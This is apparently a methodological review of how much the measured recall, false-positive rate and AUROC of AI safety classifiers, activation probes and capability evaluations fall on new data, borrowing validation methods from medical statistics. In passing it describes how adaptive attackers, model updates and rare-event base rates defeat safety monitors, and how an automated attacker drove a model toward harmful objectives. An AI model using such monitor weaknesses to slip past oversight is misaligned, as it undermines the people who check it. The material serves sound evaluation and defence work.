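# Estimating how much AI safety classifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations shrink on new data

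## Why measured performance falls on new data

Companies that run large AI models use automated tools to catch misuse, and they test whether a model has abilities that could cause severe harm. Each tool or test gets a score on one set of data, and people then rely on that score for other data, such as data from other users, a later version of the model, or new attackers. The score usually falls on the new data, and sometimes it no longer means the same thing. Medical researchers encountered this problem earlier. A formula for predicting a patient's risk of death often works less well in another hospital than in the one where it was built, and medical statisticians have developed methods to measure the drop and partly predict it. The discount is the amount by which someone lowers a reported score, or widens its interval, before relying on it elsewhere.

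### What needs a discount

A guard classifier is a separate model used to decide whether to block or refuse a text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a version that takes a user's prompt, with or without the AI's reply, and returns a harm score between 0 and 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmark prompts and 33.8% on novel ones.

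An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data.

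A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. For instance, an evaluator might give a model 50 simulated company networks and count how many it breaks into. A count of 10 is exact for those networks, but it provides only an estimate of how the model would do against real networks, or of what a skilled criminal could do with its help. That estimate could as easily be too low as too high. Most of the metrics below apply directly to guard classifiers and probes, which sort cases into harmful and harmless. A capability evaluation usually produces a success rate instead, so only some of the metrics apply to it.

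### The metrics

An operator picks a threshold, and the tool flags every case that scores at or above it. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common harmful cases are.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, involves no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with S⁺ for the score of the harmful case and S⁻ for the score of the harmless one, and counts ties as half:

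AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Medical papers call the same quantity the c-statistic.

When a tool returns probabilities, events with a predicted risk of 80% should happen about 80% of the time. One measure of this is the calibration slope, the coefficient from regressing the new outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of death from covid-19 with an average slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients. At that slope, if the predictions are otherwise well calibrated, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to a true risk of about 81%.

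### Old data and new data

Apparent performance is a model's score on the data used to build it. Internal validation tests the model on data from the same sources. Developers can hold out part of the data, use cross-validation, in which each part takes a turn as the test set, or use the bootstrap, in which they rebuild the model on many random resamples. External validation tests the model on data from a source, place or time not used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complain that researchers often split one dataset at random and call the two halves independent, when both come from the same source. Published tests of AI safety tools also often stop at internal validation. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors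 for AI agents under an attacker's control and found that six reported no test on a second benchmark or source.

Optimism is apparent performance minus expected performance on fresh data from the same population. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model of muscle injury in elite footballers, which had an apparent c-index (a close relative of the c-statistic) of 0.64. A bootstrap correction, which used no data from new clubs or seasons, reduced this to 0.59, so the optimism was 0.05.

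In this literature, "shrinkage" can mean the fall in performance on new data, but statisticians usually use the word for a remedy, in which they pull a model's coefficients toward zero, or a set of estimates toward their mean, so that the results hold up better. From here on, "shrinkage" means the fall, and the terms "shrinkage factor" and "partial pooling" refer to the remedy.

### The relative loss

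A fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 looks like a loss of one seventh. But guessing already earns 0.5, so the model had only 0.20 to lose, and it lost half of that. Medical researchers therefore measure the change against the distance from 0.5:

relative change = (new AUROC − old AUROC) / (old AUROC − 0.5)

The example, which gives a 50% loss, comes from *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* (Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues, 2022). On the same scale, the footballers' model lost 36% even within its own dataset.

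Retel Helmrich and colleagues applied the formula to 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury, which other researchers had tested 245 times on new patients. They graded each original study for risk of bias, which was high mostly because of small samples, poor handling of missing data and weak internal validation. Models from high-risk studies lost a median of 18%, while models from low-risk studies gained 8%. The high-risk models started with a higher median AUROC, 0.86 against 0.78, but scored about the same on new patients, 0.79 against 0.80. Only two of the original studies were low-risk, so the 8% gain is weak evidence that good models improve on new patients. Still, the results show that performance does not always fall, and that a high starting score can be a reason for a larger discount.

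### What a small fall in AUROC can conceal

Operators run safety tools at low false-positive rates because they cannot block one harmless user in ten. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, most of which no operator would choose. A simple model shows how much this matters. In the model, scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean d for harmful cases. Φ denotes the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

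The difference between a harmful and a harmless score has mean d and variance 2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless cases, so recall at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.326).

| AUROC | d | Recall at 1% false positives | Relative loss of AUROC from 0.99 | Share of recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | – | – |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 8% | 40% |
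| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 18% | 64% |

The tool now misses half of the harmful cases, up from one in six, although its score fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. That drop would look minor in most papers, and even the medical formula gives a loss of only 8%.

The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed, which real scores are not, so it needs checking against measured recall. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports both AUROC and measured recall at a 1% threshold for probes that detect harmful prompts. Probes with AUROCs of 0.917, 0.970 and 0.986 caught 40%, 71% and 83% of harmful prompts. The conversion gives 36%, 63% and 78%, which is close but somewhat low. It can also overestimate recall. Gao tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 at a false-alarm budget of 5%. The conversion predicts a recall of about 78%, but the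 monitor caught 64%, partly because Gao set the threshold cautiously. On a second benchmark, a monitor with a lower AUROC of 0.935 caught more, 72%. The conversion is therefore a rough substitute when a paper reports only AUROC, and any recall measured at the right threshold should replace it.

The conversion assumes that the operator re-sets the threshold on the new data, so it leaves out the further loss from keeping the old one. Shire and Kim measured this loss by building probes on one version of a language model, fixing the threshold at 1% false positives, and then replacing the model with its successor. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another case, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC depends only on how harmful cases rank against harmless ones, so if an update adds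 the same amount to every score, many cases can cross the threshold without changing AUROC. The false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two in 7 of the 18 comparisons, but AUROC did not indicate which ones those would be.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

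In the best row of the table, the tool has a recall of 83% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the requests it flags are harmful. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the tool catches 83 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so its precision is 0.8%, or about 120 false alarms for each harmful request caught. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1%. To raise it further, the operator has to cut false positives, which lowers recall. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, under the same normal model, the tool has a precision of 25% and catches a third of the harmful requests.

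Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were under attack, one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

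Two tools with nearly the same AUROC can therefore create very different workloads. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe and a language-model classifier, GLM-5.3 Flash, on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, each at its strictest preset threshold. The probe had an AUROC of 0.962 and a recall of 68%, and the classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 62%. The probe flagged 2.00% of the harmless requests, and the classifier flagged 0.27%. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, the probe would raise roughly 300 false alarms for each harmful request it caught, and the classifier roughly 43. The classifier's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, however, because it is based on only 2 flagged requests out of 750.

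Establishing a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. Gao gives log δ / log(1 − α) as the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold with confidence 1 − δ that the rate stays below α. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

### Causes of the loss

Eight causes account for most of the fall between one body of data and the next.

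- Too little data lets a model fit accidents of its sample: when Collins and colleagues built models on small samples of trauma patients, apparent AUROC ran from 0.7 to just under 1, against 0.815 for a model built on all 20,207 patients.
- Selection among many versions, or many random splits of the data, inflates the score of the winner, because the winner is partly the luckiest.
- Contamination puts test items into the training data, and it happens easily with public datasets: Shire and Kim had to remove 7,598 examples from one safety corpus because their prompts matched, word for word, prompts in the data for building and testing the probes.
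- Shortcuts tied to a data source stand in for the real signal, as in a hip-fracture model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 once researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, scanned on similar machines.
- A different population can be harder to sort, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of one large fall, from a median AUROC of 0.76 to 0.64 over 104 heart-disease models, to new patients who were more alike.
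- Different labelling changes what counts as a right answer: seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays agreed unanimously on 52.
- The passage of time changes both people and practice, so that by 2011 EuroSCORE, a European model of the risk of death in heart surgery, predicted a death rate of 7.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland, of whom 2.8% died.
- Opponents who adapt keep trying until something works: the automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built got Beam to pursue 50% of a set of harmful objectives within 30 queries each, and 84% within 256.

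Too little data, selection and contamination make the old score too high, which a clean test on fresh data from the same source would reveal. A new population, new labels, later dates and adaptive opponents can lower performance even when the old score was accurate, and more testing on data from the original source won't show by how much. Shortcuts belong in practice with this second group, because a held-out split from the same source contains the same shortcut, so a tool that relies on it still scores well.

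Of these causes, small samples, changing populations and drift are well documented in medicine. Patients do not generally try to evade a medical risk score, so performance losses measured in medicine do not account for people who deliberately reword their inputs to evade a safety classifier.

### Stating the target first

A tool's false-positive rate and recall depend on where it is used, so there is no single value of either to discount. With one fixed threshold, the probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in their main test set, but 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions in a separate collection of ordinary coding work. Both figures are correct, and the right one to start from depends on who will use the model. Sperrin and colleagues argue that a medical model is never simply "validated", only "validated for" a particular population and setting. Their example is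 a model that diagnoses heart attacks in emergency departments. Tests in Manchester hospitals are the right evidence for using it in Manchester, but are of limited value to a hospital in London.

The statement of the target should include the threshold and the unit it applies to. An AI agent may take many steps in one task, and a monitor may check each of them. Gao calculates that if a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, it interrupts 40% of harmless tasks that have ten steps. A report of "5% false positives" could mean 5% of steps or 5% of tasks.

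The period matters because use always comes after testing. Sperrin and colleagues point out that this makes some gap in time unavoidable, even when the population is exactly right. For a probe, it may make more sense to measure that gap in releases of the underlying model than in months, since a single update produced the fifteenfold rise in false alarms that Shire and Kim measured.

Finally, whoever defines the target has to decide whether it includes attackers who adapt. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam and found that their probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. As they note, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the figure describes attacks recorded before the probe was in place. It may be a fair forecast for casual misuse in the first week, but for a determined attacker who can see which attempts get through, it is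 closer to an upper bound on the probe's performance. Tests with adaptive attackers remain rare. Only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues included them.

A usable target might be recall on requests for help with cyberattacks, at a threshold that flags at most 1% of ordinary users' sessions, during the three months after release, against people who can retry but cannot see the scores. For a capability evaluation, the target would specify the people who might misuse the model, their skill and tools, and the real task that the test represents. The choice of target determines which causes of loss apply. An operator who will keep the same users and model for a month and expects no serious attackers mainly has to correct for overfitting and reuse of the test set. If the operator expects attackers to adapt, the test must include attackers who do, because no correction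 to a score from fixed data can account for what they will try next.

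## Correcting for overfitting to the development data

The first correction lowers a tool's apparent performance to what it would achieve on new data from the same population. This is usually the smallest correction, because the users, labels and attackers stay the same. It applies only to scores on the training data. A score from a clean held-out split is not inflated by overfitting, so correcting it would count the same loss twice.

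### The bootstrap

Bootstrap optimism correction imitates the collection of new datasets by resampling the one at hand. Collins and colleagues give the steps:

1. Build the model on all n examples and record its apparent performance.
2. Draw n examples at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on this resample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any selection of variables.
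4. Score the new model on the resample and on the original data, and subtract the score on the original data from the score on the resample. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

For B resamples,

corrected score = apparent score − (1/B) × Σ (score of model b on resample b − score of model b on the original data)

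About 200 resamples give a fairly precise estimate of the optimism, but Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500. The developer uses the refitted models only for this estimate and keeps the original model.

*Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the procedure to data on 2,188 heart-attack patients, of whom 6.2% died within 30 days. A logistic regression with 17 predictors had an apparent AUROC of 0.832, against 0.819 for one with 8 predictors. After correction the figures were 0.811 and 0.810, so nearly all of the larger model's advantage was optimism. In simulations, the correction worked well when there were at least ten events (here, deaths) per predictor. With only three to five events per predictor, the corrected AUROC could be up to about 0.04 too high, compared with up to 0.16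 for the apparent AUROC.

### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k parts, or folds, usually 5 or 10, then builds a model on all folds but one and scores it on the fold left out. This is repeated until each fold has been left out once. The average of the k scores estimates the performance of the final model, which the developer builds on all the data. The estimate tends to be slightly low, because each of the k models has less training data than the final one. Repeating the process with new random folds and averaging the results makes the estimate more stable.

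The developer can also pool the scores from all folds and calculate a single AUROC, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for linear probes. Pooling helps most at low false-positive rates. With 1,000 harmless examples and five folds, each fold contains only 200, fewer than the 299 needed to establish a false-positive rate below 1%. Pooling gives all 1,000. But the pooled scores come from five different probes, and if one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe ranks its own fold well.

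The operator should also set the threshold using examples outside the training data. An overfitted probe gives very low scores to the harmless examples it trained on, so a threshold that flags 1% of them may flag far more than 1% of new harmless examples.

### Shrinkage factors

Overfitting also makes predicted probabilities too extreme. A simple remedy is to multiply every coefficient of a logistic regression by a shrinkage factor S, and then re-estimate the intercept so that the average predicted risk is right. The ideal S equals the calibration slope that the original model would have on fresh data. Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed a formula for it in 1990:

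S = 1 − Q/LR

Q is the number of coefficients, not counting the intercept. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, 2 × (ln L_model − ln L_null), where L_model is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and L_null is the likelihood under a model that gives everyone the same risk. If the predictors were pure noise, LR would average about Q in a large sample, so Q/LR is roughly the fraction of the fit that noise alone would produce.

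In an ordinary case, with Q = 20 and LR = 100, S is 0.8. If the intercept is zero, a predicted risk of 95% becomes 91%. Multiplying all coefficients by the same positive number leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it does not change the AUROC, or the recall at a threshold that the operator re-sets to flag 1% of harmless cases. An S of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the AUROC should be reduced by 20%. The shrinkage matters when an operator reads the scores as probabilities, for instance by blocking every request with a predicted risk above 90%.

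The formula fails for a typical activation probe. Suppose a probe has 4,096 weights, one for each activation in a layer, and the developer trains it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples. The null model gives each example a probability of one half, so ln L_null = 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693. The best possible model gives every correct answer a probability of 1, so ln L_model cannot exceed 0. LR therefore cannot exceed 2 × 693 = 1,386, and S cannot exceed 1 − 4,096/1,386, or about −1.95. A negative factor would reverse every prediction. An S of 0.9 would require an LR of 40,960, and therefore at least 29,500 balanced examples, even if the probe fit them all perfectly.

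Probe developers normally add a penalty on large weights, so the 4,096 weights cannot vary independently and Q overstates the probe's flexibility. The formula has no term for this penalty because it was derived for models without one.

A bootstrap version of S doesn't require counting coefficients. The developer refits the model on each resample, measures each refitted model's calibration slope on the original data, and averages the slopes. In *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) compared the two versions in 15,000 simulated scenarios with correlated predictors. Each scenario had 1 to 30 measured predictors, up to 30 unmeasured ones, and between 100 and 5,000 patients. They generated 250 datasets per scenario, built a model on each, and found the ideal S by testing the model on a million simulated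 patients.

The formula overestimated S, and so corrected too weakly, when the achievable AUROC was high, and underestimated S when it was low. The direction of the bias changed at an AUROC of about 0.73, although Pate and colleagues warn that this value may depend on how they generated the data. For AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85, the bias in 95% of scenarios ranged from 0.005 to 0.387. For AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.65, it ranged from −0.580 to −0.007. Across all scenarios, the median size of the bias was 0.032 for the formula and 0.007 for the bootstrap.

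The bootstrap did less well on real data. Pate and colleagues also drew samples of 100 to 1,000 from 20,413 intensive-care patients and built models of kidney injury with 10 or 20 predictors. In six of the eight combinations of sample size and number of predictors, the formula's average was closer than the bootstrap's to the factor the models needed in the full dataset. With 20 predictors and 250 patients, for example, the models needed a factor of 0.36, while the formula gave an average of 0.45 and the bootstrap 0.50. The AUROC in these data was about 0.70, close to the point where the formula has the least bias, so these results are weak evidence about tools with higher scores.

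Safety tools often report AUROCs above 0.9, where the formula is likely to correct too little. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a widely used sample-size rule based partly on the same formula. At an AUROC of 0.90, the rule recommended far too few patients to keep the calibration slope stable. This is probably because predictors this strong almost separate the two classes in a small sample, which makes the fitted coefficients extreme. A probe with more weights than training examples can usually separate the classes completely in its training data.

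### How uncertain one estimate is

A method with little average bias can still be badly wrong for one dataset. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, estimated the shrinkage factor S for a model that predicts blood pressure from seven predictors. With 262 patients, the bootstrap estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21, so the right correction could have been anything from more than halving the model's coefficients to enlarging them by about a fifth.

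The formula also tends to shrink coefficients too little when they most need shrinking. When a sample happens to exaggerate the link between predictors and outcome, its coefficients are too large, but LR is also large, so the formula gives an S close to 1. Earlier researchers found that the formula's estimate and the ideal S are negatively correlated for this kind of model. Pate and colleagues found that the bootstrap estimate often varied much less between datasets than the ideal S did, so it would miss many of the worst cases.

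Penalties applied during fitting, such as the ridge penalty common in probes, have the same problem, because the developer has to estimate the strength of the penalty from the same data. Riley and colleagues simulated models with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. In the smallest samples, of 100 patients, some penalised models had calibration slopes near 0 on new data and others near 5. In larger samples, most slopes fell between about 0.8 and 1.2. Probes often have far more weights per example than any of these models, so a developer should check their calibration on separate data rather than assume the penalty has fixed it.

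Refitting is still useful for showing how unstable a model is. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated 1,000 models, each built on a different sample of 100 people. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. In practice a developer has only one sample, so Riley and Collins recommend rebuilding the model on perhaps 1,000 bootstrap resamples and comparing each person's predictions. A probe's developer could do the same and count how many examples cross the blocking threshold from one refit to the next.

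### Why flexible models defeat the bootstrap

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested the bootstrap on a much larger problem, predicting suicide within 90 days of a mental-health visit (*Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*). They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 9.6 million visits with over a hundred predictors. Suicide followed 2,318 of these visits, or 24 per 100,000. They then tested the model on 3.8 million visits from later years.

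The model's AUROC on the later visits was 0.81, compared with estimates of 0.83 from cross-validation and 0.88 from the bootstrap correction. Its margin above chance (0.5) was 6% smaller than cross-validation had estimated and 18% smaller than the bootstrap had. Changes in patients and care between the two periods may explain part of the fall, but not the difference of 0.05 between the two estimates, which were for the same model on the same data.

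The gap was larger in recall. When the model flagged visits above the 90th percentile of risk, the bootstrap predicted a recall of 63% and cross-validation predicted 51%, while recall on the later visits was 53%. The results were less clear at the 99th percentile, which is closer to the thresholds operators use for safety tools. The bootstrap predicted 17.5% and cross-validation predicted 11.6%, while recall on the later visits was 15.1%, with a 95% interval from 7.5% to 24.2%. Suicide followed only 710 of the later visits, too few to show which estimate was better at that threshold.

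Coley and colleagues think the cause is overlap between the resamples and the original data. The chance that a resample of n examples omits a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8% for large n, so each resample contains about 63.2% of the original examples. When the bootstrap tests a refitted model on the original data, most of those examples were in the model's training set. This matters little for a simple model, which cannot memorise individual examples. A flexible model can, so it scores well on both the resample and the original data, and the difference between the two scores underestimates the overfitting.

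The bootstrap correction can fail badly in the extreme case where a model memorises its training data. Suppose a model gives every harmful training example the highest possible score and every harmless one the lowest, but ranks new examples no better than chance. Its apparent AUROC is 1 and its true AUROC is 0.5. When the bootstrap tests a refitted model on the original data, the model correctly ranks a harmful and a harmless example if it trained on at least one of them. It trained on neither in 13.5% of pairs (0.368²), and it ranks half of those correctly. Its AUROC on the original data is therefore 1 − 0.135 × 0.5 = 0.93. The bootstrap estimates the optimism as 0.07 when it is really 0.5, so the corrected AUROC is 0.93 instead of 0.5.

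Two studies of random forests show nearly the same effect in smaller datasets. *Interpretable machine learning–based prediction of 90-day mortality after endovascular treatment* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts deaths among stroke patients. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* describes one that diagnoses a blood cancer. Both forests had an apparent AUROC of 1.000.

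| Outcome | Frequency | Bootstrap-corrected AUROC | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on later or held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.024% | 0.878 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Death after stroke treatment | 20% | 0.976 | 0.877 | 0.806 |
| Multiple myeloma | 48% | 0.989 | 0.950 | 0.955 |

For a model that memorises its training data, the corrected AUROC is 1 − 0.135 × (1 − true AUROC). If the stroke model's true AUROC is between 0.806 and 0.877, the formula gives a corrected AUROC of 0.974 to 0.983. Zhou and colleagues reported 0.976. The test AUROC of 0.806 is imprecise because the test set contained only 18 deaths, but the cross-validated AUROC is also far below the corrected one.

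Rare events probably make the problem worse, because a flexible model can closely fit the few positive cases, and most of those cases reappear in the data the bootstrap tests it on. Coley and colleagues did not design their study to separate the effects of rarity, sample size and type of model. The other two outcomes were common, though, so flexibility alone seems to be enough to cause the problem.

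A guard classifier built by fine-tuning a language model can memorise much of its training data, and refitting it 500 times would take a great deal of computation. Collins and colleagues generally advise against splitting a dataset once at random, but they accept it for models too complex to refit, provided that both parts are very large. Splitting did little harm in the suicide study, where a forest trained on half of the patients did as well on later visits as one trained on all of them. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples can also fit its training data perfectly, so its developer should use cross-validation. The bootstrap remains suitable for small models, such as a logistic regression that combines the scores of ten monitors and is trained on data with several hundred confirmed harmful cases.

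Some bootstrap variants give weight to the examples that each resample omits. Iba and colleagues found that one of them, the .632+ estimator, was less biased than the standard correction in small samples, although its estimates varied more. Coley and colleagues caution that these variants still use scores on training data and may also be too optimistic for flexible models.

### Repeating every choice inside each fold

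Building a probe involves many choices besides its weights. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a search over every layer, four ways of combining the activations of different tokens, and three penalty strengths. For a model with 32 layers, that search would cover 384 versions of the probe. If the developer picks the version with the best cross-validated AUROC and then reports that same AUROC, the selection inflates the figure.

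Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings on one part of the data and measuring performance on another. With five outer folds, the developer sets one aside and runs a second cross-validation on the other four to choose the layer, token position and penalty. The developer then refits the probe on all four with those settings, scores it once on the fold set aside, and repeats the process for each of the other folds.

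*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method for a probe that predicts whether a language model's code will be correct. Over 50 outer splits, the inner search chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and the average AUROC was 0.881. That average measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the search, rather than a probe fixed at layer 30.

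When a separate test set is available, one ordinary cross-validation is enough. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, chose one, and only then scored the probes on other datasets, so the choice of layer could not inflate those scores. Comparing all 32 layers on the test data would have reintroduced the inflation and required a separate correction.

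*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides weak evidence that the inflation from choosing settings may be small. For one language model, the AUROC was 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with standard cross-validation. For another, it was 0.788 with nested and 0.761 with standard. The evidence is weak because the standard version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring one, and the nested search varied only that number, not the layer.

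A permutation test shows how high a search can score by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies one to a scan of 29 layers, using pairs of true and false statements. The researchers randomly swapped labels within pairs, reran the whole procedure including the scan, and recorded the best AUROC. In 200 repetitions, random labels never matched the real result. The test can rule out a probe that works only by chance, but it does not measure how much a good probe's score is inflated.

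### Keeping near-duplicates in one fold

All of these methods assume the held-out examples are new to the model. Safety datasets often break this assumption because many of their prompts share a template or paraphrase the same request. If one version is in the training folds and another in the test fold, a model can score well by recognising the wording.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system reads. With a random split of the data, the detector was 100% accurate, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training. Near-duplicates do not account for the whole fall, because the withheld attacks were also of new types. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*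 (2026) reports that duplicates also inflated scores for detecting passwords and keys left in computer code, raising the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy, by up to 26%.

The remedy is to assign whole groups of related examples to folds instead of single examples. A group might contain every prompt from one template, every paraphrase of one request, all turns of one conversation, or both halves of a matched harmful and harmless pair. Coley and colleagues likewise split their data by patient, because one patient could have many visits.

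When the dataset does not record such groups, the developer has to find them. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes two checks for overlap between data sources, which also work within a single dataset. One finds prompts that share a run of 13 words. The other converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and finds pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.70 or 0.85, which can detect paraphrases that share few words. The developer can link every pair that meets either test and keep each linked cluster in one fold. A threshold of 0.70 may join unrelated prompts into one huge cluster, so it makes sense to start at 0.85 and read a sample of the pairs above and below that threshold.

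Comparing cross-validation scores from random folds and grouped folds shows how much the near-duplicates raise the score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends this comparison as a low-effort measure of leakage. In its data, random folds raised AUROC by at most 0.011, because each context appeared with both labels and recognising a context did not reveal the label. Safety datasets that take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another lack this protection. If such a dataset gives an AUROC of 0.97 with random folds and 0.90 with grouped folds, any further discount should start from 0.90. Grouped folds still include the same sources in both the training and test data, so only leaving out whole sources can test for shortcuts tied to a source.

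## Correcting for reused and leaked test sets

A held-out test set gives a fair score only if its examples never influenced the model. Developers can break this condition without training on the test set, by changing the model in response to test scores. Public test items also end up in training data. The corrections for overfitting to the development data do not cover either problem.

### Reuse, contamination and training for the test

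Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a test score that comes from using the test set to make choices about the model. It can occur even if no version of the model was trained on any test item.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, lets a model answer from memory.

Training for the test task means choosing training data that resembles the test in subject and format, without using its items. If a benchmark consists of short, blunt requests for dangerous information, a developer might train a classifier on thousands of similar requests. The classifier does get better at catching them, but its score becomes a less reliable guide to how well it handles long conversations or disguised requests.

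Testing a model on new items of the same kind removes the advantage it gets from adaptive overfitting or contamination, but not the advantage from training for the test task, because the new items require the same specialised skill. Only items of a different kind can reveal the advantage from that training.

### Inflation from picking the best version

Suppose a developer tests k versions of a classifier on the same n items, and every version has the same true accuracy p. Each measured accuracy varies around p with a standard error of

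s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The highest of the k scores will usually be above p. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the expected inflation is

inflation = m_k × s

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.04 for 30, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a true accuracy of 90% and 500 items, s is 1.34 points, so the best of 30 versions scores about 2.7 points too high.

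| Versions tried | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The number of items matters much more than the number of versions, k. Increasing the number of versions from 30 to 1,000 raises the inflation by about 60%, while increasing the number of items from 500 to 10,000 cuts it by almost 80%. A rough guess at k is therefore often good enough.

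In practice, versions of a classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are not independent. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, all the versions share part of their luck, and that part does not help one beat another. The inflation becomes m_k × s × √(1 − ρ). In the example with 30 versions, it falls from 2.7 points to 1.9 points when ρ = 0.5 and to 0.9 points when ρ = 0.9.

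A developer who has stored the predictions can avoid estimating ρ. Let d be the share of items on which one version is right and another is wrong, averaged over pairs of versions. For versions of equal accuracy,

inflation = m_k × √(d/(2n))

If pairs of versions differ in this way on 4% of 500 items, the best of 30 is inflated by 1.3 points.

The inflation is also smaller when the versions differ in true accuracy, because the winner's lead is then partly real. If the versions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of t and their errors are independent, the inflation is m_k × s²/√(s² + t²). In the example, a t of 3 points reduces the inflation from 2.7 points to 1.1.

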